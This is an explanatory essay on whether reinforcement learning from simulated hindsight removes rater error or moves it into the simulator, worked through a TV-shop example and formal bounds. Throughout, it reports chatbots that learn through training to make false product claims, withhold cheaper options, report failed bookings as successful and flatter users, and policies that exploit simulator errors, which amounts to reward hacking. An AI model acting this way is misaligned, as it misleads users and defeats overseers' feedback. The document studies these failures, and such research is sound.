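# Does Feedback Based on Simulated Consequences Fix Evaluator Error or Move It?

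## Background: rating an answer before or after its consequences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI assistant on people's judgements of its answers. Developers start with a language model that can already write fluent text and use the judgements to steer it towards answers that people like. The method works best when a reader can tell how good an answer is just by reading it. Advice is harder to judge because its value depends on what the user does with it and what happens afterwards, and the rater has usually seen neither.

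Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), in which a language model simulates the consequences of an answer and the rater sees the simulated result before rating the answer. *RLHS* appeared in the *Findings of the ACL* in July 2026. With this method, the simulator has to predict the consequences instead of the rater. Simulators make mistakes too, so the obvious worry is that the error has only moved from the rater to the simulator.

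### A television that is not 8K

A customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. A shop offers three sets. A costs $1,860 and C costs $1,438, and both are 8K. B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't give a resolution. The shop's chatbot can see the listings, but the customer can't. The chatbot tells her that B is 8K and the most affordable choice. She is pleased, gives the conversation the highest rating and buys B, but the set that arrives is 4K.

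The prices, the false claim and the purchase come from a conversation that Liang and colleagues published, with a chatbot they had trained on immediate ratings. The top marks and the 4K delivery are added here to complete the story. Their scoring rule gives 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a set without the required feature, and, for buying a suitable set, the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price paid. C would have scored 1 and A about 0.77, but she bought B, which scores −1. The score measures *true utility*, which is how well the user actually fares, independent of any rating.

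*Evaluator error* is the difference between the feedback someone gives and the feedback the answer deserves, given its real effect on the user. In this case, the error is about as large as it can be. The customer gave *foresight feedback*, a rating based on her prediction of how the television would turn out. If she had waited for the delivery, she would have given *hindsight feedback*, a rating made after seeing the consequences.

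### From ratings to a trained policy

The *policy* is the AI system in training, in this case the chatbot. The *rater* is the person whose feedback the training uses, or a model standing in for that person. In the usual arrangement the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect many such picks and fit a reward function r to them, which gives every answer a number. The Bradley–Terry model, the common choice here, links the numbers to the picks:

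P(rater prefers y to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose raters compare "B is 8K and costs only $1,010" with "C is the cheapest set listed as 8K", and pick the claim about B 88% of the time. The fitted rewards then differ by 2, because σ(2) is about 0.88.

Next comes the optimisation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the standard objective, which is to make the average reward as high as possible while paying a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the idealised case the solution has a simple form:

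new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β·r(y))

The number β sets how strongly training favors the answer with the higher reward. If the chatbot can give only these two answers and starts out overstating B in 10% of conversations, a reward gap of 2 raises that to about 45% at β = 1 and about 86% at β = 2. With a large enough β, the chatbot gives the preferred answer almost every time, even if raters preferred it in only a majority of comparisons.

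Training pipelines vary. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons. Commercial developers also combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response, among others. But the formulas above include the rater's choice, not the television itself, so if the rater chose before the delivery, the 4K panel has no effect on the training.

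### Three kinds of evaluator error

Raters go wrong in different ways, and training responds to each differently. A rough decomposition of the error on an answer y is:

error(y) = noise + bias(style of y) + (outcome the rater expects after reading y − outcome that follows)

Noise is error that has nothing to do with the answer, such as a misclick or a moment of inattention. If a fraction c of the recorded picks are coin tosses, an answer that raters prefer with probability p is recorded as preferred with probability (1 − c)p + c/2. This is closer to a half than p but on the same side, so enough data still recovers the right order. Experimental results are roughly consistent with this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models' scores on RewardBench, which tests how well they rank answers, fell from 0.843 with clean labels to 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were random and 0.757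 when half were.

Fixed bias is a preference the rater brings to the task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several found in preference data, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, and good openings regardless of what follows. A bias that raised every answer's score equally would do no harm, since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in reward, but a bias towards some answers does not cancel out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to learn such directional errors, and that a larger dataset does not reliably help. Training can even make the bias worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that stylistic features of this kind correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and at −0.12 with the choices of people, so the models favoured features that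 people, on average, slightly disliked.

The last term in the decomposition is the error that the policy itself can induce. The customer overrates the advice because it told her something false about set B, not because she already favored that set, and a bolder falsehood would have produced a higher rating. In Liang and colleagues' formal version of this point, foresight feedback is an average over the rater's beliefs after the conversation, which the conversation helps to form.

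Fixed bias and induced error are harder to separate than the formula suggests. A policy can also exploit a fixed bias, for example by writing longer answers when raters overvalue length, and raters' taste for being agreed with falls somewhere between the two. The difference is whether anyone can measure the error in advance. A developer can estimate how much raters overvalue length from a fixed set of answers and correct for it, but the size of an induced error depends on what the policy will learn to claim. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic answer-checkers, draws a related distinction between random errors, which mostly slow learning, and errors that a policy can learn to trigger, which can make learning stall or collapse. The survey covers software, mostly for checking mathematics and code, so the parallel with human raters is only suggestive.

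Work on induced error dates mainly from 2024. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reported that training raised the share of wrong reading-comprehension answers that people approved from 41.0% to 65.1%. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) found that a chatbot trained on simulated users' approval learned to report failed bookings as successful. A later re-examination on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argues that major bugs may account for much of the reading-comprehension result. With the bugs fixed and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% in the one setting it re-ran, though the post accepts that the incentive to mislead is real. OpenAI has since described a case in a deployed product, a 2025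 update to GPT-4o in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had likely amplified flattery. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that the problem extends past flattery to a general indifference to truth.

### The same sale with simulated hindsight

One way to get hindsight feedback is to wait for real consequences. OpenAI moved some way in this direction after the GPT-4o episode, when it announced in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Waiting is slow, however, and for risky advice it means letting people come to harm in order to collect the data. Simulated hindsight replaces the wait with a *consequence simulator*, the model or set of models that generates what the user does after an answer and what follows. For the television, the procedure runs like this:

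1. The policy answers. The chatbot tells the customer that B is 8K.
2. The *user simulator*, the part that predicts what the user says or does, decides. It reads the conversation and chooses A, B, C or no purchase. In the experiments of Liang and colleagues it first writes out its reasoning and then selects an option. Here it buys B.
3. The *world model*, the part that predicts the result of an action, produces an outcome. It might report that the set has arrived and is 4K.
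4. The rater judges, with both the conversation and the outcome in view. In the comparison format, the rater does this for two shops and picks the one with the better service.

After that, the reward fitting and optimisation are the same as in the pipeline above. Only the information the rater sees is different, and designers can choose how much of the outcome to reveal. Liang and colleagues use "partial hindsight", in which the customer learns some of what happened, and "oracle hindsight", in which she learns all of it. A customer who learns only about the set she bought cannot find out that the chatbot did not mention a cheaper one.

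Most steps in this procedure still use the policy's words. The user simulator needs them to predict how a customer would react, and the rater reads them at the end. Only the world model can work without them, because its input has to include that the customer bought B but not what the chatbot said about B. Withholding the conversation from the world model is a form of *decoupling*, which means arranging feedback so that the policy's words cannot change the prediction on which the feedback is based. The formal argument for the method depends on this decoupling.

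Simulated hindsight therefore addresses only one term of the decomposition, and even a perfect simulator would leave noise and fixed bias roughly unchanged. A rater who likes long answers will still like them after reading that the television is 4K, and will misclick just as often.

One language model may fill several of the roles. In the main experiments of Liang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the rater and the world model, while the policies were the smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In a variant, the chatbot's own model served as the world model. Reusing a model is convenient and saves money, but it lets a single mistake pass through every stage. For example, a model might tend to treat an expensive-sounding TV with no listed resolution as 8K. As the customer, it would accept the chatbot's claim that the TV is 8K. As the world model, it would simulate the delivery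 of an 8K TV, and as the rater, it would evaluate a record of a satisfied buyer. Nothing in that record would look wrong. Separate models would sometimes contradict one another, which a developer could notice.

### Removed, moved or exchanged

Simulated hindsight could do any of three things to the error the chatbot induced. It could remove the error, so that ratings follow what really happens to the customer. It could move the error to the simulator at the same size, so that the world model makes the mistake the customer used to make. Or it could replace the error with one of a different size and kind. Liang and colleagues report that policies trained this way serve users better, which is evidence against the second possibility but doesn't distinguish between the first and third.

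To tell the three apart, someone has to know the truth about the televisions. Take 200 sales in which the chatbot called the set 8K, and suppose that 100 of the sets really were 8K and 100 were 4K. Suppose also that the rater has no other faults, and approves a sale exactly when she thinks the customer got an 8K set. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Feedback | 4K sales approved (of 100) | 8K sales rejected (of 100) |
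| --- | --- | --- |
| Foresight | 90 | 0 |
| Simulated hindsight, error removed | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated hindsight, error moved | 90 | 0 |
| Simulated hindsight, error exchanged | 20 | 15 |

The counts need two further checks. The first is to give the rater the real outcome in place of the simulated one. Any mistakes that disappear came from the simulator, while those that persist are her own and would not be fixed by a better simulator. The second is to change only the sales talk. The chatbot describes the same 4K television once plainly and once in glowing terms, the simulated customer buys it both times, and the developer checks whether the world model's outcome changes. If it does, the policy can still induce the error, because its sales talk now affects the simulator's prediction as it previously affected the customer's judgment.

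An exchanged error is the hardest to judge, because a lower count does not guarantee a better policy. In the last row of the table, the mistakes fall from 90 to 35. If those 35 are scattered at random, they resemble label noise, and training can mostly work despite them. But suppose the 20 approved 4K sets all have listings that give no resolution. The reward for recommending such sets is then always too high, so training will push the chatbot to recommend them more often, until a mistake that affected a fifth of the 4K sales affects most of them. Researchers would miss this if they counted errors only on the answers the chatbot gave before training, so they have to repeat the count on the answers it gives afterwards.

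## The formal case that simulated outcomes remove an error

Liang and colleagues defend simulated hindsight with two definitions and, in an appendix, a lemma and a theorem. They use the definitions to argue that hindsight removes the AI's reason to distort a forecast. The lemma and theorem concern how far into the future the rater has to see. The defense relies mostly on the definitions, which depend on a condition that a developer can easily break.

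### Two ways to value an answer

The setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of someone who acts step by step without seeing everything that matters. At step t the world is in a state s_t, the user takes an action a_t, and she gets a reward r(s_t, a_t) that depends on her preferences. Her conversation with the AI ends at step k, and from then on she acts. Her utility up to N steps later is

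U = γ^k · r(s_k, a_k) + … + γ^(k+N) · r(s_(k+N), a_(k+N))

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the television example nearly everything depends on one purchase, so U is simply the score from the scoring rule.

The user also has an internal state z, which holds her beliefs and might hold her mood or the focus of her attention. Write EU(s, z) for the utility she can expect if the world is in state s and her internal state is z. The state s settles what comes of each action, and z settles which actions she takes. Liang and colleagues let everyone share the same account of how the world changes and put all disagreement into beliefs about its present state. For the television, that means disagreement about whether set B is 8K. The two values are then:

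foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the rater's belief given z

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the world model's belief given w

Here w is the world model's own internal state. For a language model, that comes down to whatever is in its prompt.

In the foresight value, z determines both what the user does and which world the rater expects her to find herself in. The policy's words shape z, so they affect the foresight value in both ways. In the hindsight value, z determines only what the user does. That effect has to stay, because advice helps people by changing what they do. Liang and colleagues require that z not "contaminate the prediction of any given action's outcome".

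An example with invented probabilities shows the difference. After the false sales talk, the customer is 98% sure that B is 8K. Buying B is worth 1 if she is right and −1 if she is wrong, so the foresight value of the lie is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. An honest answer sends her to C and leaves her 30% sure that B is 8K. C is worth 1 if B is unsuitable and about 0.70 if B would have met her needs for less money, which averages to 0.91, so the lie scores higher. If a world model that has seen only the listings is used instead, and it also gives B a 30% chance of being 8K, buying B is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. C is still worth 0.91, so the honest answer scores higher.

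### Why the simulator may be wrong

Suppose the world model is too generous to B and gives it a 60% chance of being 8K. B is now worth 0.2 and C about 0.82, so the honest answer still wins. The more important point is that nothing the chatbot writes can move the 60%. For a single purchase, the two values of an answer y reduce to:

foresight(y) = Σ P(a | y) · F(a, y)

hindsight(y) = Σ P(a | y) · W(a)

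The sums run over the possible purchases a. P(a | y) is the chance that the answer y leads to purchase a, F(a, y) is what the rater expects the purchase to be worth after reading the answer, and W(a) is what the world model predicts it to be worth. W can be wrong by any amount, but it does not depend on y. This is what Liang and colleagues mean when they write that the AI "has no incentive to manipulate" the simulator's inaccuracies. Their published abstract can also extend the result to outcomes sampled from the AI's own world model, because the argument requires W to be independent of the conversation but does not require it to be accurate.

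In terms of the earlier decomposition, decoupling turns an induced error into something closer to a fixed bias. The rater's error about B, F(B, y) minus B's real worth, can grow during training as the chatbot finds more persuasive things to say. The simulator's error, W(B) minus B's real worth, stays the same throughout training, so a developer can measure it in advance.

This is an improvement, but it doesn't remove every incentive to lie, because the policy still controls P(a | y), the customer's choice. If the world model gave B more than about an 87% chance of being 8K, B would outscore C, and the chatbot would be rewarded for talking her into B by any means that worked, including false claims. The next section covers policies that steer people towards outcomes the simulator overrates.

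### Keeping the conversation out of the prediction

All of this assumes that w does not depend on y. Liang and colleagues say explicitly that a designer must ensure this, and for a language model they suggest leaving the interaction out of the world model's prompt. If the conversation stays in the prompt, W(a) becomes W(a, y), and the hindsight formula has the same form as the foresight formula. Because the same simulator is used for every conversation, a phrase that skews its output in one will probably do so in others.

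The paper leaves it unclear whether the experiments met the condition. A caption describes the outcomes as independent of what the AI wrote, but the paper prints prompts only for the chatbot and the customer, and none for the world model. If anything, the pseudo-code suggests that the outcomes could depend on the AI's answer. It stores the answer as the user's first observation, and the function that generates the next state takes the user's current observation as an input, so the answer would reach the world model at the first step. This is weak evidence because the notation may be loose. The same loop also draws later actions from the AI's policy, although the definitions have the user acting. Still, the central theoretical claim depends on what the world model receives as input, which the paper does not show. The check described earlier, in which the purchase stays the same and only the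 sales talk changes, would settle the question for any particular implementation.

A shop is also an unusually easy place to meet the condition, because the world model needs only "She bought B" and B's listing. Liang and colleagues suggest extending hindsight to programming, with the example of a user who wants code to fit a curve to some data. One solution fits the data perfectly and another shows small deviations. A rater might prefer the perfect fit without realising that it will do badly on new data, which testing the code would reveal. But here the code is the answer, and a simulator can't predict how it will perform without reading it. Running the code avoids this problem because an interpreter ignores comments, whereas a language model that simulates the run might be swayed by a comment that praises the method. The same difficulty arises for a draft letter to a landlord, or for any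 reply whose main effect is on how the user feels. A designer could give the simulator a neutral summary of the answer, but the model that writes the summary has to read the answer and could itself be swayed.

Decoupling also has a drawback, because under the definitions it keeps the policy's true statements from influencing the simulator along with its false ones. Suppose the chatbot has information that customers keep returning set A with faulty panels, and the world model lacks it. The chatbot warns the customer, and she buys C. The warning earns no credit for saving her from a faulty set, because the world model would have predicted that A would work. If A had been cheaper than C, the warning would even have lost points.

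The rater still reads the conversation as well as the outcome. In a study of how closely the simulated customers matched real ones, Liang and colleagues asked participants to consider "both your shopping experience and the item you ultimately purchased" before choosing the better store. Raters need the conversation because, if they saw only that the customer had bought a 4K television, they could not tell whether the chatbot had lied or the customer had ignored good advice. But the conversation can still affect the rating in at least two ways. The chatbot's charm may sway the rater even when the outcome is known, and the rater must still guess about anything that the outcome report omits. If the report covers only the television's resolution, the chatbot gains nothing by lying about the resolution, but it can still gain by making up a claim that the set will last fifteen years. Decoupling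 therefore protects the rating only on the points that the simulation covers.

### What Lemma 1 and Theorem 1 bound

No rater can wait for the whole future, so the feedback has to stop somewhere. Lemma 1 limits the cost of stopping after N steps. Let D be the true difference in utility between two policies over an unlimited future, and D_N the difference over the future up to step N. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, then

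|D_N − D| ≤ γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

In the proof, the steps up to N cancel because D and D_N agree on them. At each remaining step, the two policies can differ by at most the discounted range of rewards, and summing these bounds gives the right-hand side.

With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is about 2.19 at N = 20 and about 0.09 at N = 50. For comparison, the largest possible difference between any two policies is 20. The bound roughly halves with every six or seven additional steps.

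Theorem 1 carries the bound over to a rater's choices. It assumes a "Boltzmann-rational" rater, one who picks the better of two histories with a probability that rises smoothly with the gap between them. For two histories that start from the same information and differ in total reward by R, the chance that she prefers the first lies in the range

σ(κ · (R ± bound))

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model and the bound is the one from Lemma 1. The number κ measures how reliably she picks the better history. (Liang and colleagues write β for it, a letter already in use here for the strength of training.)

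If κ = 1 and the true gap is 0.5, a rater who saw the whole future would prefer the better history 62% of the time. For a rater who sees only 20 steps, the theorem guarantees only that this probability is between 16% and 94%, so she might usually prefer the worse history. With 50 steps, the range is 60% to 64%. A developer can bring the feedback as close as they like to that of a rater who sees the whole future by choosing a long enough horizon.

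Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0, where the bound with these numbers is 18, which is almost no guarantee. The theorem is relevant to manipulation because once the rater has seen N real steps, a chatbot can mislead her only about later steps, and discounting limits how much those can matter.

The word "real" is essential here because neither result contains a term for simulator error. The steps up to N cancel in the proof because D and D_N describe the same events, and if a simulator generates those steps, they no longer cancel. The omission makes more sense given that, in a 2024 workshop version, Liang and colleagues credited the theoretical benefit to simply delaying human feedback, which requires no simulator.

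Such a term is easy to add. Suppose that at every step, for either policy, the simulated reward can differ from the real one by up to ε. The difference between the two policies can then be off by a further

2ε · (1 − γ^(N+1)) / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.1, which is a twentieth of the reward range, the two sources of error compare as follows:

| Steps seen (N) | Bound from cutting the future off | Added bound from simulator error | Total |
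| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18.00 | 0.20 | 18.20 |
| 10 | 6.28 | 1.37 | 7.65 |
| 20 | 2.19 | 1.78 | 3.97 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 1.99 | 2.08 |

A longer horizon almost eliminates the error that Lemma 1 covers, but no horizon brings the total below 2. These figures are worst cases. For example, a simulator that overrates every television equally does no harm, because the excess cancels when the rater compares two shops. But the table optimistically assumes that step 50 is as easy to simulate as step 1. If ε grows with distance, a longer simulation could make the feedback worse.

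The formal case therefore does not limit how much harm a simulator's mistakes can cause. The definitions allow for a wrong simulator, but the lemma and the theorem limit harm only for outcomes that really happen.

### Luck and outcome bias

Even with a perfect simulator, the rater still has to estimate the hindsight value. That value is an average over all the outcomes possible under the world model, but a rater typically sees only one, which may be lucky or unlucky.

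People find it hard to set luck aside when they judge decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, along with the results. The students had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the result was no evidence of whether the decision was sensible. They still showed outcome bias by rating the thinking as better when things had turned out well, although those who were asked said outcomes should not count. A rater with this bias will give a chatbot a bad mark for recommending a reliable television if her set happens to be the one in a hundred that fails.

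This matters less for training than one might expect. If raters gave numerical scores in proportion to the outcomes, good and bad luck would average out over thousands of conversations, and the reward would track expected results, which is what a developer wants. Liang and colleagues describe their method this way, as repeated sampling that increases the expected hindsight value. But the data they collect are comparisons between two shops, which record which shop won but not by how much.

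Suppose one shop recommends a refurbished television for $900, and nine in ten of these work. Another recommends a new set for $1,000 that always works. Scored roughly as in the television example, a working refurbished set earns 1, a dead one earns −1, and the new one earns 0.9. The new set is the better advice because it averages 0.9, while the refurbished set averages 0.8. Yet a rater who sees one outcome from each shop and always picks the better one will choose the refurbished set 90% of the time. Collecting more comparisons makes the developer more certain of the wrong ranking. A less decisive rater does better, because a large loss affects her choice more than a small gain. The refurbished set wins 49% of comparisons when κ = 1 and 56% when she is more decisive, at κ = 5. Sampling a single future can therefore add a systematic bias, not just noise, in favour of advice that usually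 turns out slightly better but occasionally turns out very badly.

The rater could sample more futures, which is easier in simulation than in real life. If the rater sees ten simulated purchases from each shop and compares the averages, the refurbished set wins about 35% of the time. With fifty, it wins about 11%. Hardly anyone will read fifty delivery reports, so in practice the rater would see a summary such as "46 of 50 sets worked". That summary is again a forecast, but the world model makes it, and the chatbot can't influence it if the decoupling holds.

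### The option not taken

A customer who sees how her purchase turned out also learns little about the alternatives. Suppose the chatbot sells her set A and never mentions that the cheaper C is 8K too. Her true utility is only 0.77, but the simulated delivery goes well and looks no different from one after a sale worth 1. Theorem 1 does not cover this case because it assumes that the rater responds to the user's true reward, which she cannot work out here. Training on such ratings gives the chatbot no incentive to claim that B is 8K, but also none to mention C. Liang and colleagues observed one of their trained chatbots withholding information in this way (see the section on training experiments).

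Their remedy is oracle hindsight, which reveals more information so that the customer can see she overpaid. Their marketplace experiments showed little difference between partial and oracle hindsight, and they concluded that the main problem there was misjudged consequences rather than missing information. That may not carry over to settings where nobody mentioned the best option. A shop has a short list of products to reveal, but a person asking whether to leave her job has no such list, so someone has to decide which alternatives to simulate.

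Revealing more outcomes also creates more opportunities for outcome bias. In Baron and Hershey's money gambles, students rated a decision as better when the rejected option turned out badly than when it turned out well. Similarly, a rater who learns that the television she passed over broke within a week may credit the chatbot for luck. Sampling many futures for every option would address this problem too, but it would require many more simulations.

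However, more samples don't correct a mistake that all the samples share. If the world model gives B a 90% chance of being 8K when the real chance is 30%, one simulated delivery will probably be wrong, and fifty will show about 45 satisfied customers. The rater then has a misleading result with very little visible uncertainty, and more reason than before to trust it.

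## The formal case that optimisation brings the error back

Even if a chatbot can't make a decoupled simulator overrate a television, it can learn to recommend the televisions the simulator already overrates, and training will reward it for doing so.

Decoupling stops the policy from distorting a prediction, because it keeps the policy's words from reaching the simulator. The policy can still steer towards a bad prediction if the simulator has a mistake somewhere and the policy gets enough training to find it.

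### Three products, one of them overrated

The figures in this example are invented. A shop sells three products, X, Y and Z, and customers buy whatever the chatbot recommends. The utilities are averages over customers, on the same scale as before.

| Product | True utility | Simulated utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Z | −0.3 | 0.7 |

The simulator is wrong by at most 0.1 on X and Y, and by 1 on Z. Suppose the untrained chatbot recommends X and Y equally often, and Z in one conversation in a thousand. A developer who checked the simulator against ordinary sales would rarely see Z, and so would conclude that the simulator was accurate.

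Now train the chatbot with simulated utility as the reward, using the formula from the background section, in which each recommendation's old probability gets multiplied by e^(β·reward):

| Training strength β | Conversations that recommend Z | Average simulated utility | Average true utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 7% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
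| 30 | 40% | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 84% | 0.67 | −0.16 |

Light training helps a little, because the simulator correctly ranks X above Y. Heavier training does more and more harm, while the simulated utility keeps rising. The chatbot never changed the 0.7, and it didn't have to lie about Z, since these customers follow its advice.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example with the same structure. A model gives each of two outputs 49% of the time and a third output 2% of the time. The third is the least acceptable, scoring 0.4 against 0.9 and 0.6 for the other two, but a misspecified reward ranks it highest, at 0.64 against 0.62 and 0.48. On the untrained model's outputs, these figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between the reward and true acceptability. Most developers would be happy with that correlation, but strongly optimising the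 reward leads the model to the worst output. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes this pattern central to its account of reward hacking, in which optimisation breaks a correlation that held for the starting policy and lowers true reward.

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a level of the shooting game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, and then trained an agent inside the imitation. The agent found a way of moving that sometimes kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. In one configuration, agents got a perfect score of 2,100 most of the time in the simulator but did worse than a random policy in the real game. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the agent also learned to extinguish fireballs in flight, which the real game doesn't allow. The agent exploited the simulator's errors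 without persuading anyone, but it could read the network's internal state, which gave it more information than a chatbot would normally have.

### Why some reversal almost always exists

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define this failure in terms of rankings. Write J_real(π) for the value of a policy π in the real world and J_sim(π) for its value in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

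J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π)

*Model exploitation* is optimisation that favours π′ in such a pair. In the shop, the simulator reverses the order of X and Z, and of Y and Z. It gets the numbers for X and Y wrong but their order right, so this pair does not count.

Their main theorem is that a reversed pair almost always exists. The two exceptions are cases where every policy is equally good, in the simulator or in reality, and simulators that rank every pair of policies exactly as reality does. Any other simulator is exploitable on every policy set that contains an "open subset", which roughly means that the set includes some policy whose probabilities can all shift slightly, in any direction, without the policy leaving the set.

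The proof considers small changes to a policy. At any given policy, one direction of change raises the real value fastest, and one raises the simulated value fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair. A simulator can avoid reversed pairs only if the directions agree throughout the open subset. With finitely many states and actions, value is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so agreement in even one small region implies that the simulator ranks all policies correctly.

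This can happen even when the simulator ranks every product correctly, as it would if Z's simulated utility were 0.1 instead of 0.7. Suppose one chatbot always recommends Y, and another recommends X in 85% of conversations and Z in the rest. The second chatbot has higher utility in reality, at 0.465 against 0.4, but lower utility in the simulator, at 0.44 against 0.45. That reversal is harmless if training runs to the end, because the simulator's top policy, always recommending X, is also the best one in reality.

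Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the theorem's reversals persist even among policies within any fixed distance of the best, and among nearly deterministic ones. But if all the candidates are within 0.05 of the best policy, choosing the wrong one loses at most 0.05.

Restricting the choice to a finite list of policies is sometimes safer. If the corrected shop can choose only between always X, always Y and always Z, nothing is reversed. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) proved a general version of this for reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They showed that on a finite policy set, under mild conditions, every reward function has a different but meaningful stand-in that reverses no pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the same conditions don't guarantee a safe stand-in for a simulator. Their counterexample is a task with three policies that every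 possible simulator ranks in the same order, so no simulator with a different ranking exists, safe or unsafe. It doesn't show that finite sets make exploitation inevitable, and they leave open which conditions would guarantee a safe stand-in.

The theorem also may not strictly cover chatbots. The theorem assumes a finite world that the policy observes fully, but a chatbot cannot observe what its customer believes. A language model also has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible conversations, so the policies it can represent may not contain an open subset. The chatbot could still be unsafe, but the theorem can't show that it is.

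### A wrong simulator acts like a wrong reward

Reward hacking, as Skalse and colleagues define it, is the same kind of reversal with two reward functions in place of two simulators. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show how to turn any case of exploitation into a case of hacking. They define a new reward for each action in each state, equal to how much more often π′ takes that action than π does, with later steps discounted. In the real world, π′ then beats π under the new reward by the sum of the squares of those differences, which is always positive. π still scores higher under the true reward, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders.

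In the shop example, suppose π always recommends X and π′ always recommends Z. The new reward is 1 for Z and −1 for X, so π′ scores 2 higher than π. For this pair of policies, a developer with the right reward and a wrong simulator is in the same position as one with a perfect simulator and a reward for selling Z. Simulated hindsight is therefore still vulnerable to reward hacking.

The reverse construction fails because two rewards can rank actions differently regardless of their consequences, and no mistake about consequences could produce that conflict. For example, a rater may prefer long answers whatever their consequences.

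Skalse and colleagues proved that, on the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can avoid hacking only if one of them is constant or they rank policies identically. Rewards fitted to foresight feedback and to customers' immediate ratings both fail this test, so the proof does not favour either method. Each reward reverses the true ranking of some pairs of policies. The comparison depends on how much harm those reversals do and how easily training finds them.

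### How far ahead a slightly wrong simulator stays safe

To exclude trivial reversals, Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a margin m. (They write ε, which already has another meaning above.) A simulator is exploitable at margin m only if π outperforms π′ by more than m in reality and π′ outperforms π by more than m in the simulator.

They then use the simulation lemma, a result from Kearns and Singh (2002) that limits the gap between a policy's simulated and real value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, sharpened it. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the simulator has the rewards right. Let δ be the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next state, over all states and actions. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter under the discount γ. Then for every policy:

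original lemma: |J_sim − J_real| ≤ h(h − 1)δ

sharpened lemma: |J_sim − J_real| ≤ h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

The second bound comes from comparing the simulated and real futures from the same start. After one step they share at least 1 − δ of their probability, after two steps at least (1 − δ)², and so on. Rewards cancel on the shared part, so only the rest can contribute to the gap. The original proof adds another δ at every step, so the total probability it counts eventually exceeds 1. With δ = 0.05 and h = 100, the original bound is 495, although no policy can be worth more than 100, and the sharpened bound is about 83.

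Unlike the earlier table of simulator errors, the lemma lets the possible error grow with distance, because one wrong state leads to others.

A reversal at margin m requires the simulated and real values of the two policies to differ by more than 2m in total. If the lemma allows each policy a gap of at most m, no such reversal can exist. Solving for the longest horizon at which this holds gives Theorem 2, the safe horizon:

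H = [(1 + m) + √((1 − m)² + 4m/δ)] / 2

With m = 1 and δ = 0.01, H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11. At this effective horizon of 11 steps, a simulator that misplaces at most 1% of the probability cannot reverse the ranking of two policies whose true values differ by more than one step's full reward, out of a possible 11. If it misplaces 10%, the safe horizon drops to about 4 steps, and at 0.1% it rises to about 33. Over this range, a simulator has to be about ten times as accurate for the safe horizon to be three times as long.

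The loss that matters most to a developer is how far the policy that looks best in the simulator falls short of the best policy in reality. Lobel and Parr also show that this loss is at most twice the gap in the lemma, or up to 2 out of 11 in the 11-step example.

These guarantees are hard to use because δ is a maximum over every state and action. A simulator that is right about 99.9% of ordinary purchases but completely wrong about Z has δ = 1, so the safe horizon is 1 + m, barely more than a single step. δ cannot be inferred from average accuracy, and an optimised policy may spend most of its time in situations that count for little in that average.

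But actual reversals can be much smaller than the theorem allows. Bhamidipaty and colleagues built two exploitable simulators of a three-state world with an effective horizon of 10. The simulators were exploitable by margins of at most 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem's limits were 8.79 and 8.52. The smaller reversal came from the simulator with the larger δ, so the direction of a simulator's errors can matter more than their size. A sharper proof couldn't lower the limit, because other simulators reach it exactly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this that improvement must come from how developers train simulators.

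### Selection with small, independent errors

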